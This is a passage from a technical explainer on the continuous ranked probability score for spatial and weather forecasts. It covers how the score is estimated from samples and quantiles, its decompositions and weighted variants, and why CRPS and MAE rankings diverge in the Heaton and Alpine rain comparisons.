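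Researchers disagree about which estimator to use, partly because they have different aims. Zamo and Naveau recommend the ordinary estimator for judging the samples a user receives, and the fair one for judging what the model could do with unlimited samples. The scoringrules package uses the ordinary estimator by default, because people usually have to make decisions from the samples they have. Two weather papers, *Stress-Testing Dynamical and Generative Downscaling Using Subseasonal Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* (2026) and *Super-Resolving Coarse-Resolution Weather Forecasts With Flow Matching* (2026), use the fair estimator to compare models with different numbers of samples. If some entrants in a spatial contest supply an exact Gaussian distribution and others supply 50 samples, the fair estimator is the better choice, because the Gaussian formula already gives the score for unlimited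 samples.

The fair estimator is fair only when the samples are independent draws from the same distribution, according to *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods that minimize an (un)fair score* (2026). *GenCast* (2023), which presents a diffusion model for weather, uses the ordinary estimator partly because its samples don't meet this condition. They start from a limited set of estimates of the current weather, so making more samples means reusing starting points. The fair estimator also needs at least two samples, since with one it divides by zero. If a model outputs only a point forecast, its score is the absolute error.

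### Computing the score from quantiles

Other models supply quantiles. Since the CRPS is twice the integral of the quantile loss over all levels, one can estimate it by doubling the average loss over evenly spaced levels. With m quantiles, the best levels are 0.5/m, 1.5/m, …, (m − 0.5)/m, the midpoints of m equal slices of probability. With three quantiles, they are 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6. If the quantiles at these levels are 0, 2 and 7 mm and the gauge reads 3 mm, the losses are 0.50, 0.50 and 0.67 mm, and twice their average is 1.11 mm.

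The ordinary estimator gives the same number for samples of 0, 2 and 7 mm, and the two calculations always agree at these levels. For quantiles, however, the ordinary estimator is nearly unbiased. Zamo and Naveau found that a few tens of quantiles at the midpoint levels gave a more accurate score than several hundred at levels of 1/m, 2/m and so on.

Pairing a value with itself causes a bias with samples but almost none with quantiles, because each quantile represents one slice of the distribution. Two draws from the same slice are close together, so a distance of zero is nearly right. A random sample represents the whole distribution, so a second draw could land anywhere in it. Applying the fair estimator to quantiles therefore corrects for a bias that is almost absent, which makes the score too low by about 1/m. With 32 quantiles this is about 3%, the figure Castruccio gives for his experiment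 with Alpine rain. He used the fair estimator for models that supplied 32 samples and the average quantile loss for those that supplied 32 quantiles.

The choice of quantile levels also matters. The 19 quantiles in Castruccio's common format for the past contests contain no information about the distribution within its top and bottom 5%. In the rain example, the 95% quantile is 10.4 mm. Two models with the same 19 quantiles would get the same score on any measure computed from them, even if one gave no probability to amounts above 11 mm and the other gave some to amounts as high as 200 mm.

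Averaging the quantile loss only over levels from 5% to 95% also biases the result upward, because the expected loss is small in the tails. For the true rain distribution, twice the average loss over the 19 levels is 1.67 mm instead of 1.60 mm, and for a correct Gaussian forecast the result is also about 5% too high. Dividing the sum of the losses by 20 instead of 19 brings both within 1% of the correct value on average, but it cannot recover what the model predicted for the heaviest rain.

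Quantile regression forests, which are random forests that estimate quantiles, can return fewer distinct values than the number of quantiles requested, because many neighbouring levels can get the same value. When Zamo and Naveau requested 1,002 quantiles from such a forest, they got about 100 different values on average. In simulations with only 30 distinct levels at random positions, the repeated values biased the score, usually upwards. They recommend interpolating between the distinct values before scoring, and treating even the average score with caution if there are fewer than about 30 distinct values.

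### Why the method of computation matters for rankings

The table gives the expected score of the same forecast, the true rain distribution, computed in six ways.

| What the model supplies | Calculation | Expected CRPS (mm) |
|---|---|---|
| full distribution | exact | 1.60 |
| 10 random samples | ordinary estimator | 1.76 |
| 10 random samples | fair estimator | 1.60 |
| 10 quantiles, from 5% to 95% in steps of 10% | ordinary estimator | 1.62 |
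| 10 quantiles, from 5% to 95% in steps of 10% | fair estimator | 1.46 |
| 19 quantiles, from 5% to 95% in steps of 5% | twice the average quantile loss | 1.67 |

The highest score is 21% above the lowest, although the forecasts are equally good. The differences shrink with more samples or quantiles, but they are still about 3% with 32. Some of the leads in Castruccio's experiment were only 2% or 3%, so using the wrong estimator could create or erase such a lead without any change in a model's predictions.

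Scores computed in different ways should therefore not share a ranking unless the organiser has checked that the methods give nearly the same result for the same distribution. Castruccio's combination meets this condition, because the fair estimator has no bias for independent samples and the average loss over 32 midpoint quantiles has very little. Using the ordinary estimator for the samples would have put the models that supplied samples at a disadvantage of about 3%. Organisers can avoid much of the problem by asking every entrant for the same number of samples, or for quantiles at the same midpoint levels. They should also publish the estimator with the scores, because readers can't infer it from a CRPS of, for example, 1.62 mm.

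## What the continuous ranked probability score rewards and what it misses

The CRPS gives forecasters no reason to report something other than what they believe. If a forecaster believes that rainfall follows a certain distribution, no other forecast has a better expected CRPS under that distribution.

### Propriety

A scoring rule with this property is called proper. Propriety is the counterpart, for whole distributions, of consistency for point forecasts. With S(F, y) as the score of a distribution F when the outcome is y, the rule is proper if

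E S(G, Y) ≤ E S(F, Y)

for every forecast F whenever Y has the distribution G. It is strictly proper if every forecast other than G has a worse expected score. Waghmare and Ziegel credit the first clear statement of the idea to a 1956 paper by John McCarthy, better known for designing the programming language Lisp.

The CRPS is strictly proper for distributions with a finite mean. At a threshold x, the observation's step s(x) equals 1 with probability G(x), so the expected squared gap is (F(x) − G(x))² + G(x)(1 − G(x)). Integrating over all thresholds gives

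E CRPS(F, Y) = ∫ (F(x) − G(x))² dx + ∫ G(x)(1 − G(x)) dx.

The forecaster has no influence over the second integral, and the first is zero only if F and G are the same.

Small changes to the score can remove this property. Suppose an organiser left out the spread term and scored forecasts by E|X − y|, the average distance from a draw to the reading. In the rain example, an honest forecast would have an expected score of 3.2 mm, but a forecaster who claimed to be certain of no rain would do better, with 2.0 mm. The absolute error of the median is proper but not strictly proper, because every distribution with the right median gets the same expected score (Pic, Dombry and colleagues, 2024, *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation*).

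Propriety guarantees that the true distribution scores best in the long run, but does little to determine how two wrong forecasts will rank. Waghmare and Ziegel note that different proper scores can rank imperfect forecasts differently even with unlimited data. Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, similarly distinguish between rewarding honesty and rewarding quality. Since every spatial model is wrong to some extent, its rank depends on which mistakes the score penalises most.

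### Miscalibration, discrimination and uncertainty

A mean CRPS of 0.75 mm doesn't reveal whether a model states poor probabilities or simply can't tell wet places from dry ones. To separate the two, statisticians split the score into three parts:

mean CRPS = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty.

Uncertainty is the score of a forecast that gives every test location the same distribution, made up of all the test readings, so it depends only on the data. The other two parts require recalibrating the model's forecasts, which means adjusting them until the stated probabilities match what happened. Miscalibration is how much recalibration improves the model's score. Discrimination is how much better the recalibrated forecasts score than the common distribution.

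Recalibration is simple for yes-or-no events. If it rained at 45% of the locations given a 30% chance of rain, the analyst replaces 30% with 45%. Recalibrating whole distributions is harder because usually no two locations have the same forecast distribution. Grouping identical forecasts then puts each location in its own group, so its recalibrated forecast is the observed value. That forecast gets a perfect score of zero, so the split attributes the model's whole score to miscalibration.

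Hersbach published a widely used alternative in 2000 for forecasts that consist of samples. If a model supplies m values at each location, the reading should fall below the midpoint between the ℓth smallest value and the next about ℓ/m of the time. His miscalibration term adds up the squared departures from these shares, weighting each by the average gap between the two values. It is closely related to the rank histogram, a chart of where the readings fall among the sorted samples. Hersbach defined discrimination as the remainder, and *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* (Arnold, Walz and colleagues, 2024) shows that it can therefore be negative. It can also be nonzero for a model that makes the same forecast everywhere.

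Arnold and colleagues recalibrate differently. They call one forecast larger than another if it gives at least as high a probability of exceeding every threshold. They then replace the original forecasts with the set of distributions that has the lowest mean CRPS on the test data, on the condition that a larger forecast gets a larger or equal replacement. This condition prevents the replacements from simply copying the observations and ensures that neither miscalibration nor discrimination can be negative.

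For one-day rain forecasts at Frankfurt Airport from a set of 52 weather model runs, the mean CRPS was 0.75 mm and the uncertainty was 1.21 mm. The new method gives a miscalibration of 0.34 mm, which implies a discrimination of 0.80 mm. A slightly modified version of Hersbach's method gives a miscalibration of only 0.08 mm, so a miscalibration value means little unless the analyst names the method. The new method also fits its replacement forecasts to the same readings it uses to score them, so even a perfectly calibrated model will usually show some miscalibration on a small test set.

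Kriging needs extra care because its variances differ from place to place. The distribution functions of two normal distributions with different standard deviations always cross, so neither forecast is larger than the other and the pair is not comparable. With few comparable pairs, the replacements again reproduce the observations. Arnold and colleagues solve this by comparing forecasts only over a range that covers all the readings, which they widen until the part outside it contributes less than a thousandth of the mean CRPS. For one set of neural network forecasts with normal distributions, this raised the share of comparable pairs from zero to about 90% or more.

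The split helps a modeller decide whether to work on calibration or discrimination, which the total score alone cannot do. In tests on rain at four European cities, the raw weather model runs discriminated very well but were poorly calibrated. Statistical corrections improved the CRPS. Corrections that assumed a fixed shape for the distribution kept more of the discrimination, while flexible ones achieved better calibration.

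### The cost of stating the wrong spread

For Gaussian forecasts the cost of a misstated spread has an exact formula. Suppose that a model's errors are normal with mean zero and standard deviation 1, and that the model states a normal distribution with standard deviation s. Measured from the point forecast, the observed value Y has variance 1 and a draw X from the forecast has variance s². Their difference has variance 1 + s², and the mean absolute value of a normal variable with mean zero is √(2/π) times its standard deviation. Therefore

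E|X − Y| = √(2/π) · √(1 + s²).

Two draws from the forecast differ with variance 2s², so half their average distance is s/√π. Subtracting gives

expected CRPS = √(2/π) · √(1 + s²) − s/√π.

The table also shows the expected logarithmic score, or log score. The log score is −log f(y), where f is the forecast's probability density and y is the observed value. It is also strictly proper. It depends only on the density at y, whereas the CRPS takes account of how close the rest of the distribution is to y.

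| Stated standard deviation (true value 1) | Expected CRPS | Change from correct spread | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (point forecast) | 0.798 | +41% | infinite |
| 0.25 | 0.681 | +21% | 7.53 |
| 0.5 | 0.610 | +8% | 2.23 |
| 1 | 0.564 | | 1.42 |
| 2 | 0.656 | +16% | 1.74 |
| 4 | 1.033 | +83% | 2.34 |

The CRPS penalizes overconfidence only mildly. If a model's predicted spread is half the true spread, its 90% intervals contain only 59% of the readings, yet its CRPS is 8% worse than it would be with the correct spread. A calibrated model with errors 8% larger would score the same, so a modest advantage in accuracy can outweigh seriously misleading intervals. This is a good reason to report coverage alongside the CRPS.

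The continuous ranked probability score penalizes a forecast twice as much for doubling the true spread as for halving it. Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani (2025), in *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting*, prove that overstating the spread is always penalized more than understating it by the same factor, whatever the shape of the distribution. The expected penalty is the area under the squared difference between the forecast and true cumulative distribution functions, ∫(F − G)² dx. If the true standard deviation is 1, stating 0.5 gives half the area that stating 2 does, because swapping F and G leaves the area unchanged and shrinking the horizontal axis by half, which turns standard deviations of 1 and 2 into 0.5 and 1, halves it.

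The log score has the opposite bias for normal distributions. Halving the spread adds 0.81 to the expected score and doubling it adds 0.32, because a narrow distribution has a very low density at readings far from its centre. Buchweitz and colleagues found the same bias in most of the distribution families they studied that vary only in scale, but the reverse in some less common ones.

They also found this pattern in real rankings from a collection of Covid-19 forecasts and a retail forecasting contest. Teams with unusually wide distributions generally ranked at least as high by the log score as by the CRPS, while teams with unusually narrow ones generally ranked at least as high by the CRPS as by the log score.

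A model's average log score is infinite if the model gave zero density to even one observed reading. The log score also requires a density, which a model that supplies only samples doesn't provide. For a Gaussian forecast, the log score grows with the square of a large error, while the CRPS grows in proportion to the error, so a few gauges with large errors can decide a ranking by the log score.

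Bias makes the CRPS favour wider distributions. If every forecast is too high by one standard deviation of the error that remains after removing the bias, the spread that scores best is about 1.5 times that standard deviation, because the extra width partly covers the bias. Leutbecher and Haiden, in *A new tool to understand changes in ensemble forecast skill*, warn that developers who tune a biased weather model on the CRPS will give it too much spread. Users who then remove the bias get forecasts that are too wide. Leutbecher and Haiden recommend also scoring the forecasts after correcting the bias.

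The CRPS can get worse for reasons that have little to do with stated uncertainty. When ECMWF updated its weather model, the CRPS for high-altitude temperatures in the tropics worsened by several percent. A Gaussian approximation attributed 86% of this to a change in bias of less than 0.1 K, 14% to larger random errors, and less than 0.1% to changes in the spread of the forecasts.

### Stating where the errors are large

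The table assumes equal errors everywhere, but spatial models usually make larger errors far from the observations. A model can estimate its typical error correctly and still fail to show which parts of the map are unreliable. The CRPS penalises this failure, while MAE does not.

Suppose two models make identical point forecasts, with normal errors that have a standard deviation of 0.5 at half the test locations and 2 at the rest. One model uses the correct standard deviation at each location. Its expected CRPS is 0.564 times the average standard deviation of 1.25, or 0.705. The other uses the pooled standard deviation of 1.46 everywhere and has an expected CRPS of 0.780. Both models have an MAE of 0.997.

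Choosing a different single spread hardly helps, since the best one scores 0.772. If the second modeller instead gave every location the actual mixture of small and large errors, the forecasts would have the right coverage at every level over all locations combined, but they would still score 0.764. The remaining difference from the first model's 0.705 is due to discrimination, meaning that the first model separates the reliable places from the unreliable ones.

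The reward for stating how the spread differs between locations is small when that spread varies less. With error standard deviations of 0.8 and 1.2, stating one pooled spread raises the CRPS by only about 1%. Similarly, *Understanding the link between ensemble mean error variance, spread-error ratio, mean error* (Leutbecher and Haiden, 2020) reports that the CRPS appears to be only weakly sensitive to day-to-day changes in the spread of weather forecasts. Two models with nearly equal CRPS may therefore differ considerably in how well they show where the map is unreliable.

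### Scale dependence

The CRPS is in the units of the data, so the same relative error raises it more where the uncertainty is larger. In the kriging example, the standard deviation was 7.2 mm near the gauge and 11.8 mm far from it. Doubling the stated spread would raise the CRPS on average by about 0.66 mm near the gauge and 1.08 mm far from it.

Bolin and Wallin (2019) show in *Local Scale Invariance and Robustness of Proper Scoring Rules* that this can produce odd rankings. They consider two observations with true standard deviations of 0.1 and 1. Suppose one model overstates the first standard deviation by 100%, and another overstates the second by 30%. The first error adds 0.009 to the CRPS for its observation and the second adds 0.011, so the model with the much larger relative error ranks higher.

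When an analyst hides one station at a time and predicts it from the others, the stations without close neighbours have the widest predictive distributions and so contribute most to the average CRPS. MAE also gives these stations the most influence, and mean squared error gives them even more because their influence grows with the square of the standard deviation.

Dividing a model's score by that of a reference method might seem to solve the problem, and weather forecasters often do this, but the resulting skill scores are generally improper. Bolin and Wallin instead propose the scaled CRPS. With the sign reversed so that lower is better, it is

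SCRPS(F, y) = E|X − y| / E|X − X′| + ½ log E|X − X′|.

The first term measures the error relative to the forecast's own spread. On its own, it would reward very wide forecasts, which the logarithm prevents. The scaled CRPS is strictly proper, and it penalizes a small relative mistake equally whatever the true spread. It also reverses the asymmetry in the table. For a Gaussian, halving the forecast spread adds 0.23 to the expected score and doubling it adds 0.14.

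A simulation study compared how often the CRPS, the scaled CRPS and the log score pick the right model. It simulated 2,000 Gaussian fields with 100 observations each, hid each observation in turn, and compared the true model with models whose correlations faded slightly too fast or too slowly. The scaled CRPS and the log score picked the true model more often than the CRPS did. With enough data all three would find the true model, so the difference is in how much data they need.

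Real data can be far more uneven. Bolin and Wallin fitted a regression to pedestrian counts on 227 street segments in Stockholm. Leaving out about 20 of the busiest segments halved the average CRPS but changed the scaled CRPS much less. On such data, comparing models by CRPS largely means comparing their predictions for the busiest streets.

The user may want this unequal weighting. Bolin and Wallin give the example of disease counts in counties of different sizes, where weighting every county equally would make each person in a small county count for more. A water manager who cares about volumes has a similar reason to let a 20 mm error count more than a 2 mm error. But Ólafsdóttir, Rootzén and Bolin (2023), in *Locally tail-scale invariant scoring rules for evaluation of extreme value forecasts*, argue that places with milder storms have built their infrastructure for milder storms, so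 accuracy matters as much there as in places with more severe storms. The ordinary CRPS suits questions about total amounts, while the scaled CRPS suits choosing a correlation model that must work everywhere.

The scaled CRPS divides by the forecast's spread, so it can't score a forecast whose spread is zero. Point forecasts have no spread, so the direct comparison with MAE is lost. The score also fails when all of a generative model's samples at a dry place are 0 mm, which is common with rain. Bolin and Wallin suggest adding a small constant to the spread in their general formula, but the user has to choose the constant, and the scores depend on it.

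They also describe a robust CRPS that stops counting distances beyond a set limit. In their simulations, it reduced the harm from one corrupted reading. It would have been a poor choice for the emergency version of SIC2004, where the extreme readings came from the release that the map was supposed to show.

### Heavy rain and other extremes

The CRPS barely penalizes errors in the tails of a predicted distribution. Suppose a model predicts the true rain distribution from the earlier example up to 20 mm, but puts all the remaining probability on exactly 20 mm. It then rules out heavier rain, which falls on 0.7% of days, or two or three days a year. Yet its expected CRPS is only 0.00013 mm worse than the ideal 1.6 mm, a difference of less than 0.01%. This is because the CRPS squares the differences between the two probability curves, which are already below 0.01 in the tail.

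Scoring only the days with heavy rain is improper, because the best strategy is then to predict a storm every day. If an organiser kept only the days with more than 20 mm in this example, a forecaster who always predicted 20 mm plus an exponential amount with a mean of 5 mm would have an average CRPS of 2.5 mm, while an honest forecaster would get 21.4 mm. Researchers call this the forecaster's dilemma, and Leutbecher (2016), in *Ensemble Verification II*, warns that such an evaluation "is bound to discredit skillful forecasters". Multiplying each day's score by a weight that depends on the observed rain is also improper.

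The threshold-weighted CRPS avoids this by weighting the thresholds instead of the days:

∫ w(x) (F(x) − s(x))² dx.

If w(x) is 1 above 20 mm and 0 below, the score measures how well the model predicts the probability of exceeding each amount above 20 mm. It includes every day, even dry ones, so a false alarm worsens the score. An organiser can also add extra weight above a high threshold and keep the ordinary CRPS below it. Ólafsdóttir and colleagues recommend that the user of the forecasts, not the forecaster, choose the weights. They also offer a scaled version for regions where the size of extreme events varies by location.

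Weighting the score helps only a little. In the example, the model that rules out more than 20 mm still has a weighted score only 0.4% worse than that of the true distribution. Ólafsdóttir and colleagues discuss a more general limit, which other researchers have proved. Mixing the true distribution with a tiny share of one that has a much heavier tail barely changes the expected score, but it completely changes the predictions for the most extreme events.

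Ólafsdóttir and colleagues reply that the same argument applies to ordinary quantities such as the variance, and that no score can detect a difference too rare to show up in the data. This is a fair defence for events that nobody has observed, but not for the 20 mm example, where a few years of readings would be enough to find the mistake. Comparing how often the rain exceeds 20 mm with the stated probability of zero would reveal it. The log score would too, because it becomes infinite the first time more than 20 mm falls.

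### Dependence between places

The ordinary CRPS scores each location separately, so it doesn't measure how well a model captures the relationship between errors at different places. Suppose that ten gauges in a valley have errors with a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.8 between every pair. A model that treats the errors as independent can have the best possible expected CRPS at every gauge. But its standard deviation for the error in the total across the ten gauges will be 3.2, when the true value is 9.1.

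Scoring the total directly is the simplest remedy. Pic and colleagues show that if one applies the same transformation, such as a sum or maximum, to the forecast and the observations, the resulting score is still proper. In this example, the CRPS of the total is 15% worse for the model that assumes independence.

If no single total matters most, one can score all the locations together. Gneiting and Raftery introduced the energy score, which treats the values at all locations as the coordinates of one point. It replaces the absolute difference in the CRPS with the straight-line distance between points:

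E‖X − y‖ − ½E‖X − X′‖.

The energy score is strictly proper but not very sensitive to dependence. For two gauges with a true correlation of 0.8, a forecast that assumes independence has an expected energy score only about 3% worse than the correct forecast. Studies reviewed by Pic and colleagues found that the score is more sensitive to errors in the mean than to errors in the correlations, and that it discriminates less well between forecasts as the number of locations grows.

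The variogram score targets the dependence directly. It compares the predicted and observed differences between pairs of locations:

Σ wᵢⱼ (E|Xᵢ − Xⱼ|ᵖ − |yᵢ − yⱼ|ᵖ)².

Here p is a power that the analyst chooses, and the weights wᵢⱼ usually give more influence to pairs that are close together, where the dependence is strongest. With p = 1, the forecast that assumes independence has an expected score 3.7 times that of the correct forecast for the same two gauges. However, the variogram score is unaffected by any error that is the same everywhere, so a map 10 mm too high at every location gets the same score as the correct map. The variogram score is therefore useful only alongside a score that detects bias, such as the CRPS.

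Scoring location by location also penalises a misplaced storm twice, once where the rain fell and once where the model put it, so a blurred map can score better than a realistic one. Pic and colleagues describe methods that compare neighbourhoods and tolerate displacements smaller than the neighbourhood.

All of these remedies except the neighbourhood methods need joint predictions, such as samples of whole maps. Castruccio's 19 quantiles per location contain no information about how the locations are related. An organiser who wants to score valley totals has to ask for whole maps before the contest starts.

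## When the two rankings disagree

The model with the lowest MAE can still overestimate or underestimate the size of its errors, so it may not rank first by the CRPS. For unbiased forecasts with normal errors, a simple formula gives how much higher another model's MAE can be while its CRPS is still lower.

### The condition for normal errors

Suppose model A's errors have a standard deviation of a, and A states a normal distribution with a standard deviation of s. Model B's errors have a standard deviation of b, and B states b correctly. Each model's MAE is about 0.80 times the standard deviation of its errors, so A has the lower MAE whenever a is smaller than b. The expected CRPS, from the formula in the previous section, is

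A: (√(2(a² + s²)) − s) / √π

B: b / √π.

B therefore has the lower CRPS whenever

b < √(2(a² + s²)) − s.

If A's errors have a standard deviation of 1 and its predicted standard deviation is 0.25, the right-hand side is 1.21. Suppose B's errors have a standard deviation of 1.1, which is below that limit, and its predicted standard deviation is also 1.1. A then has the lower MAE (0.798 against 0.878) and B has the lower CRPS (0.621 against 0.681), each by about 9%.

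The table gives the limit for other stated spreads when A's errors have a standard deviation of 1.

| Spread that A states | Readings inside A's 95% intervals | B has the lower CRPS if its error is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (point forecast) | 0% | 1.41 |
| 0.25 | 38% | 1.21 |
| 0.5 | 67% | 1.08 |
| 0.75 | 86% | 1.02 |
| 1 | 95% | 1.00 |
| 1.5 | 99.7% | 1.05 |
| 2 | over 99.9% | 1.16 |
| 3 | over 99.9% | 1.47 |

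If A's stated spread is correct, no model with larger errors can have a better CRPS, so this kind of reversal requires A to be miscalibrated. Moderate miscalibration is rarely enough. If A's stated spread is three quarters of the true spread, A loses only to calibrated models whose errors are at most 2% larger. Understating the spread can never reverse the ranking when the other model's errors are more than 41% larger, because the worst case is a stated spread of zero, but there is no such limit when the stated spread is too large.

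When both models misstate their spreads, the one with the lower √(2(error² + spread²)) − spread has the lower CRPS. *Analytical Expressions for CRPS* (Villez, 2017) gives an exact formula, derived from the same two-draw form of the CRPS, for forecasts that mix several normal distributions.

Bias does not usually make the two rankings disagree. In the Gaussian approximation that ECMWF uses to explain changes in the CRPS, the score depends on the variance of the errors, the bias, and the ratio of spread to error. Only the ratio has no effect on MAE. For a model with the right spread, a bias of half a standard deviation raises both MAE and the CRPS by about 12%.

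### Skewed data, uneven spread and the wrong summary

Rainfall is far from normally distributed, and a model can get the mean and variance right but the shape wrong. In the earlier rain example, with a 60% chance of a dry day, the true distribution has a mean of 2 mm and a standard deviation of 4 mm. Suppose one model predicts a normal distribution with those values and moves the probability below zero to 0 mm. Its expected CRPS is 1.83 mm, which is 15% worse than the 1.60 mm of a model that predicts the true distribution. If both use 2 mm as their point forecast, they tie on MAE and RMSE. A model with the right shape could therefore make somewhat larger point errors and still have the lower CRPS.

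A single spread for the whole map has a similar effect. In the earlier example of two models with identical point forecasts, the one with a pooled spread had a CRPS of 0.780, compared with 0.705 for the other. A third model with errors 10% larger everywhere, but the right spread at each location, would have a worse MAE than the pooled-spread model but a better CRPS.

*Does non-stationary spatial data always require non-stationary random fields?* (2014) compares a model whose spatial correlation changes across the map with one whose correlation is the same everywhere. The more flexible model had a much better log score and a slightly better CRPS, but its RMSE was no better. The paper concludes that the small gain in CRPS gives no evidence that the extra computing time was worthwhile.

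Other disagreements come from the choice of point forecast, not from the model. In the rain example, a forecaster who submits the mean of the true distribution has a higher MAE than one who predicts no rain anywhere, but a lower CRPS (1.60 mm against 2.00 mm). If the first forecaster submits the median instead, the two tie on MAE and the disagreement disappears. It makes sense to rule out this cause before looking for a flaw in a model's stated uncertainty.

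The two scores tend to agree when one model simply centres its forecasts better. Hu, Steinsland and colleagues (2018), in *Spatial Modelling of Temperature and Humidity*, predicted both quantities in southern Norway on 7 December of five consecutive years, with 20 test locations a year. Joint models could use a reading of one quantity to improve the prediction of the other, and in four of the five years they did better than separate models on MAE, mean squared error and the CRPS. In 2009 some stations were very warm but dry, so humidity was a misleading guide to temperature. The CRPS for temperature was 1.15 with the separate model and 1.46 with a joint model that used the humidity reading.

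### Twelve methods on one satellite image

The comparison by Heaton and colleagues reports MAE and the CRPS for twelve methods on the same 42,740 test pixels, so it shows how often the rankings differ in practice. The organisers computed the CRPS from a normal distribution centred on each team's point prediction. Its standard deviation was the team's standard error or, if the team supplied only 95% intervals, the interval width divided by 3.92. Because both scores use the same point prediction and the CRPS assumes a normal distribution for every method, any disagreement between the rankings must come from the size of the errors and the stated spread.

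The table lists the methods in order of MAE. The interval score, for which lower is better, is the average width of the 95% intervals plus a penalty of 40 times the distance by which a reading falls outside its interval.

| Method | MAE (°C) | RMSE (°C) | CRPS (°C) | Interval score | Coverage | CRPS ÷ MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic partial differential equations (SPDE) | 1.10 | 1.53 | 0.83 | 8.85 | 97% | 0.75 |
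| Nearest-neighbour Gaussian process | 1.21 | 1.64 | 0.85 | 7.57 | 95% | 0.70 |
| LatticeKrig | 1.22 | 1.68 | 0.87 | 7.55 | 96% | 0.71 |
| Periodic embedding | 1.29 | 1.79 | 0.91 | 7.44 | 93% | 0.71 |
| Multi-resolution approximation | 1.33 | 1.85 | 0.94 | 8.00 | 92% | 0.71 |
| Gapfill | 1.33 | 1.86 | 1.17 | 34.78 | 36% | 0.88 |
| Spatial partitioning | 1.41 | 1.80 | 1.02 | 10.49 | 86% | 0.72 |
| Local approximate Gaussian process | 1.65 | 2.08 | 1.17 | 10.81 | 83% | 0.71 |
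| Covariance tapering | 1.87 | 2.45 | 1.32 | 10.31 | 93% | 0.71 |
| Fixed rank kriging | 1.96 | 2.44 | 1.44 | 14.08 | 79% | 0.73 |
| Metakriging | 2.08 | 2.50 | 1.44 | 10.77 | 89% | 0.69 |
| Predictive process | 2.15 | 2.64 | 1.55 | 15.51 | 83% | 0.72 |

The rankings differ most clearly for Gapfill and the multi-resolution approximation. They tie on MAE at 1.33 °C, but Gapfill's CRPS is 24% higher. Gapfill is the only method in the table not based on a Gaussian process. It predicts each missing pixel from a small neighbourhood by sorting and quantile regression. Its intervals contained only 36% of the readings.

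Gapfill's results also fit the theory well. If its errors were normal, a coverage of 36% would mean that its stated spread was about 24% of the true spread. With an MAE of 1.33 °C, that implies a CRPS of 1.14 °C, close to the published 1.17 °C. By the condition above, calibrated methods with errors up to about 22% larger should then beat Gapfill on the CRPS. The local approximate Gaussian process, whose MAE was 24% higher, tied with it.

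Only one of the 66 pairs of models reverses order between the two rankings. Gapfill is ahead of spatial partitioning by 6% on MAE but behind it by 15% on the CRPS. The prediction intervals explain only part of this reversal, because partitioning also has the lower RMSE. Fixed rank kriging has a lower MAE than metakriging but ties with it on the CRPS.

The four leaders are in the same order on both scores. For eleven of the twelve methods, the CRPS is between 0.69 and 0.76 times the MAE, near the 0.71 expected of a calibrated normal forecast. The MAEs differ by a factor of almost two, so for most pairs of methods the differences in accuracy outweigh the differences in stated uncertainty. Dividing the CRPS by the MAE is a quick way to find a method like Gapfill, but the 0.71 benchmark holds only for normal errors. In the rain example, a perfect model whose point prediction is the median has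 a ratio of 0.80.

MAE and the CRPS can rank methods in the same order but show different gaps between them. The SPDE method, which approximates a Gaussian process by solving an equation on a mesh, leads the nearest-neighbour process by 9% on MAE but by only 2% on the CRPS. It falls to fifth on the interval score. Castruccio notes that only the three methods with the lowest CRPS had 95% intervals that reached their nominal coverage.

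The two rankings reverse more sharply among Castruccio's own top entries on this image. His graph neural network had a lower MAE than TabICL and an RMSE about 6% lower, but TabICL had the lower CRPS, 0.80 °C against 0.85 °C. He estimated these CRPS values from 19 quantiles, which leave out the tails, and for a typical method about a fifth of the test pixels fell beyond even the extrapolated tails. The CRPS gap is therefore only approximate.

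### The simulated field

The same twelve teams also predicted a field that the organisers had simulated from a Gaussian process. The two rankings differed much more here, with 11 of the 66 pairs of teams changing places. The six lowest MAEs ran only from 0.61 to 0.65, so the stated spread had more influence on the CRPS order. Some of the swaps are meaningless, such as the one between the nearest-neighbour process and spatial partitioning, which differ by only 0.01 on each score.

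Seven of the swaps involve the SPDE method, which came second on MAE (0.62) and ninth on the CRPS (0.59). Its 95% intervals were too wide, the opposite of Gapfill's problem. They contained practically every test value, so the interval score of 7.81 is close to their average width. That width corresponds to a predictive standard deviation of about 2.0, more than twice the method's RMSE of 0.86. With that standard deviation and an MAE of 0.62, the formula for normal errors gives a CRPS of 0.58, which is 0.01 below the published figure.

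The multi-resolution approximation ranked first on both MAE and the CRPS. Among the five methods with the lowest RMSE, Heaton and colleagues found little difference at pixels close to the training data, which made up 81% of the test set. The methods differed more at longer distances, and by more on the CRPS than on RMSE. A test set made up mostly of pixels close to the training data can therefore hide a disagreement between the rankings that matters for predictions farther away.

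The results for the predictive process changed in opposite directions on the two measures between an earlier version of Heaton and colleagues' paper and the published one. This method reconstructs the field from its values at a limited set of points, which makes the variance too small unless the modeller adds a correction.

| Predictive process | MAE | CRPS | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| satellite, earlier version | 2.05 | 1.85 | 75% |
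| satellite, published version | 2.15 | 1.55 | 83% |
| simulated, earlier version | 0.89 | 0.79 | 77% |
| simulated, published version | 1.06 | 0.76 | 89% |

The revised entry is worse than the earlier one on both datasets by MAE (5% and 19%) but better on both by the CRPS (16% and 4%). A team tuning on MAE alone would have kept the earlier entry.

Each dataset is a single field, and Heaton and colleagues call the results on the simulated one suggestive but not conclusive. A 2% lead on one image could be due to chance, but the coverage failures are too large for chance to explain.

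### Rain over the Alps

Castruccio's experiment with Alpine rain, published in November 2026, repeats the comparison over many days with strongly skewed data. He used daily totals from CERRA-Land, a reanalysis that reconstructs past weather by combining a weather model with observations. The map has 7,670 land cells on a 5.5 km grid. On each of 983 wet days from 2021 to 2025, every method received the rain totals for a random 2% of the cells (153 cells, about 40 km apart) or 0.5% (38 cells) and predicted the rest. Methods could also learn from an archive of complete maps covering the 3, 10 or 30 years up to the end of 2019.

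He wrote down the procedure before opening any data from 2020 or later, and used 24 days of 2020 to make the remaining choices. He reported RMSE, the CRPS, and Brier scores for rainfall above 10 mm and above 25 mm, but not MAE.

Three of the methods matter most here. Archive kriging takes the mean of each cell and the covariance between cells directly from the archive, and predicts a normal distribution. Censored-Gaussian kriging, described earlier, works on a hidden Gaussian scale and allows for dry days. The diffusion model generates whole maps of rain and uses the archive kriging prediction as one of its inputs.

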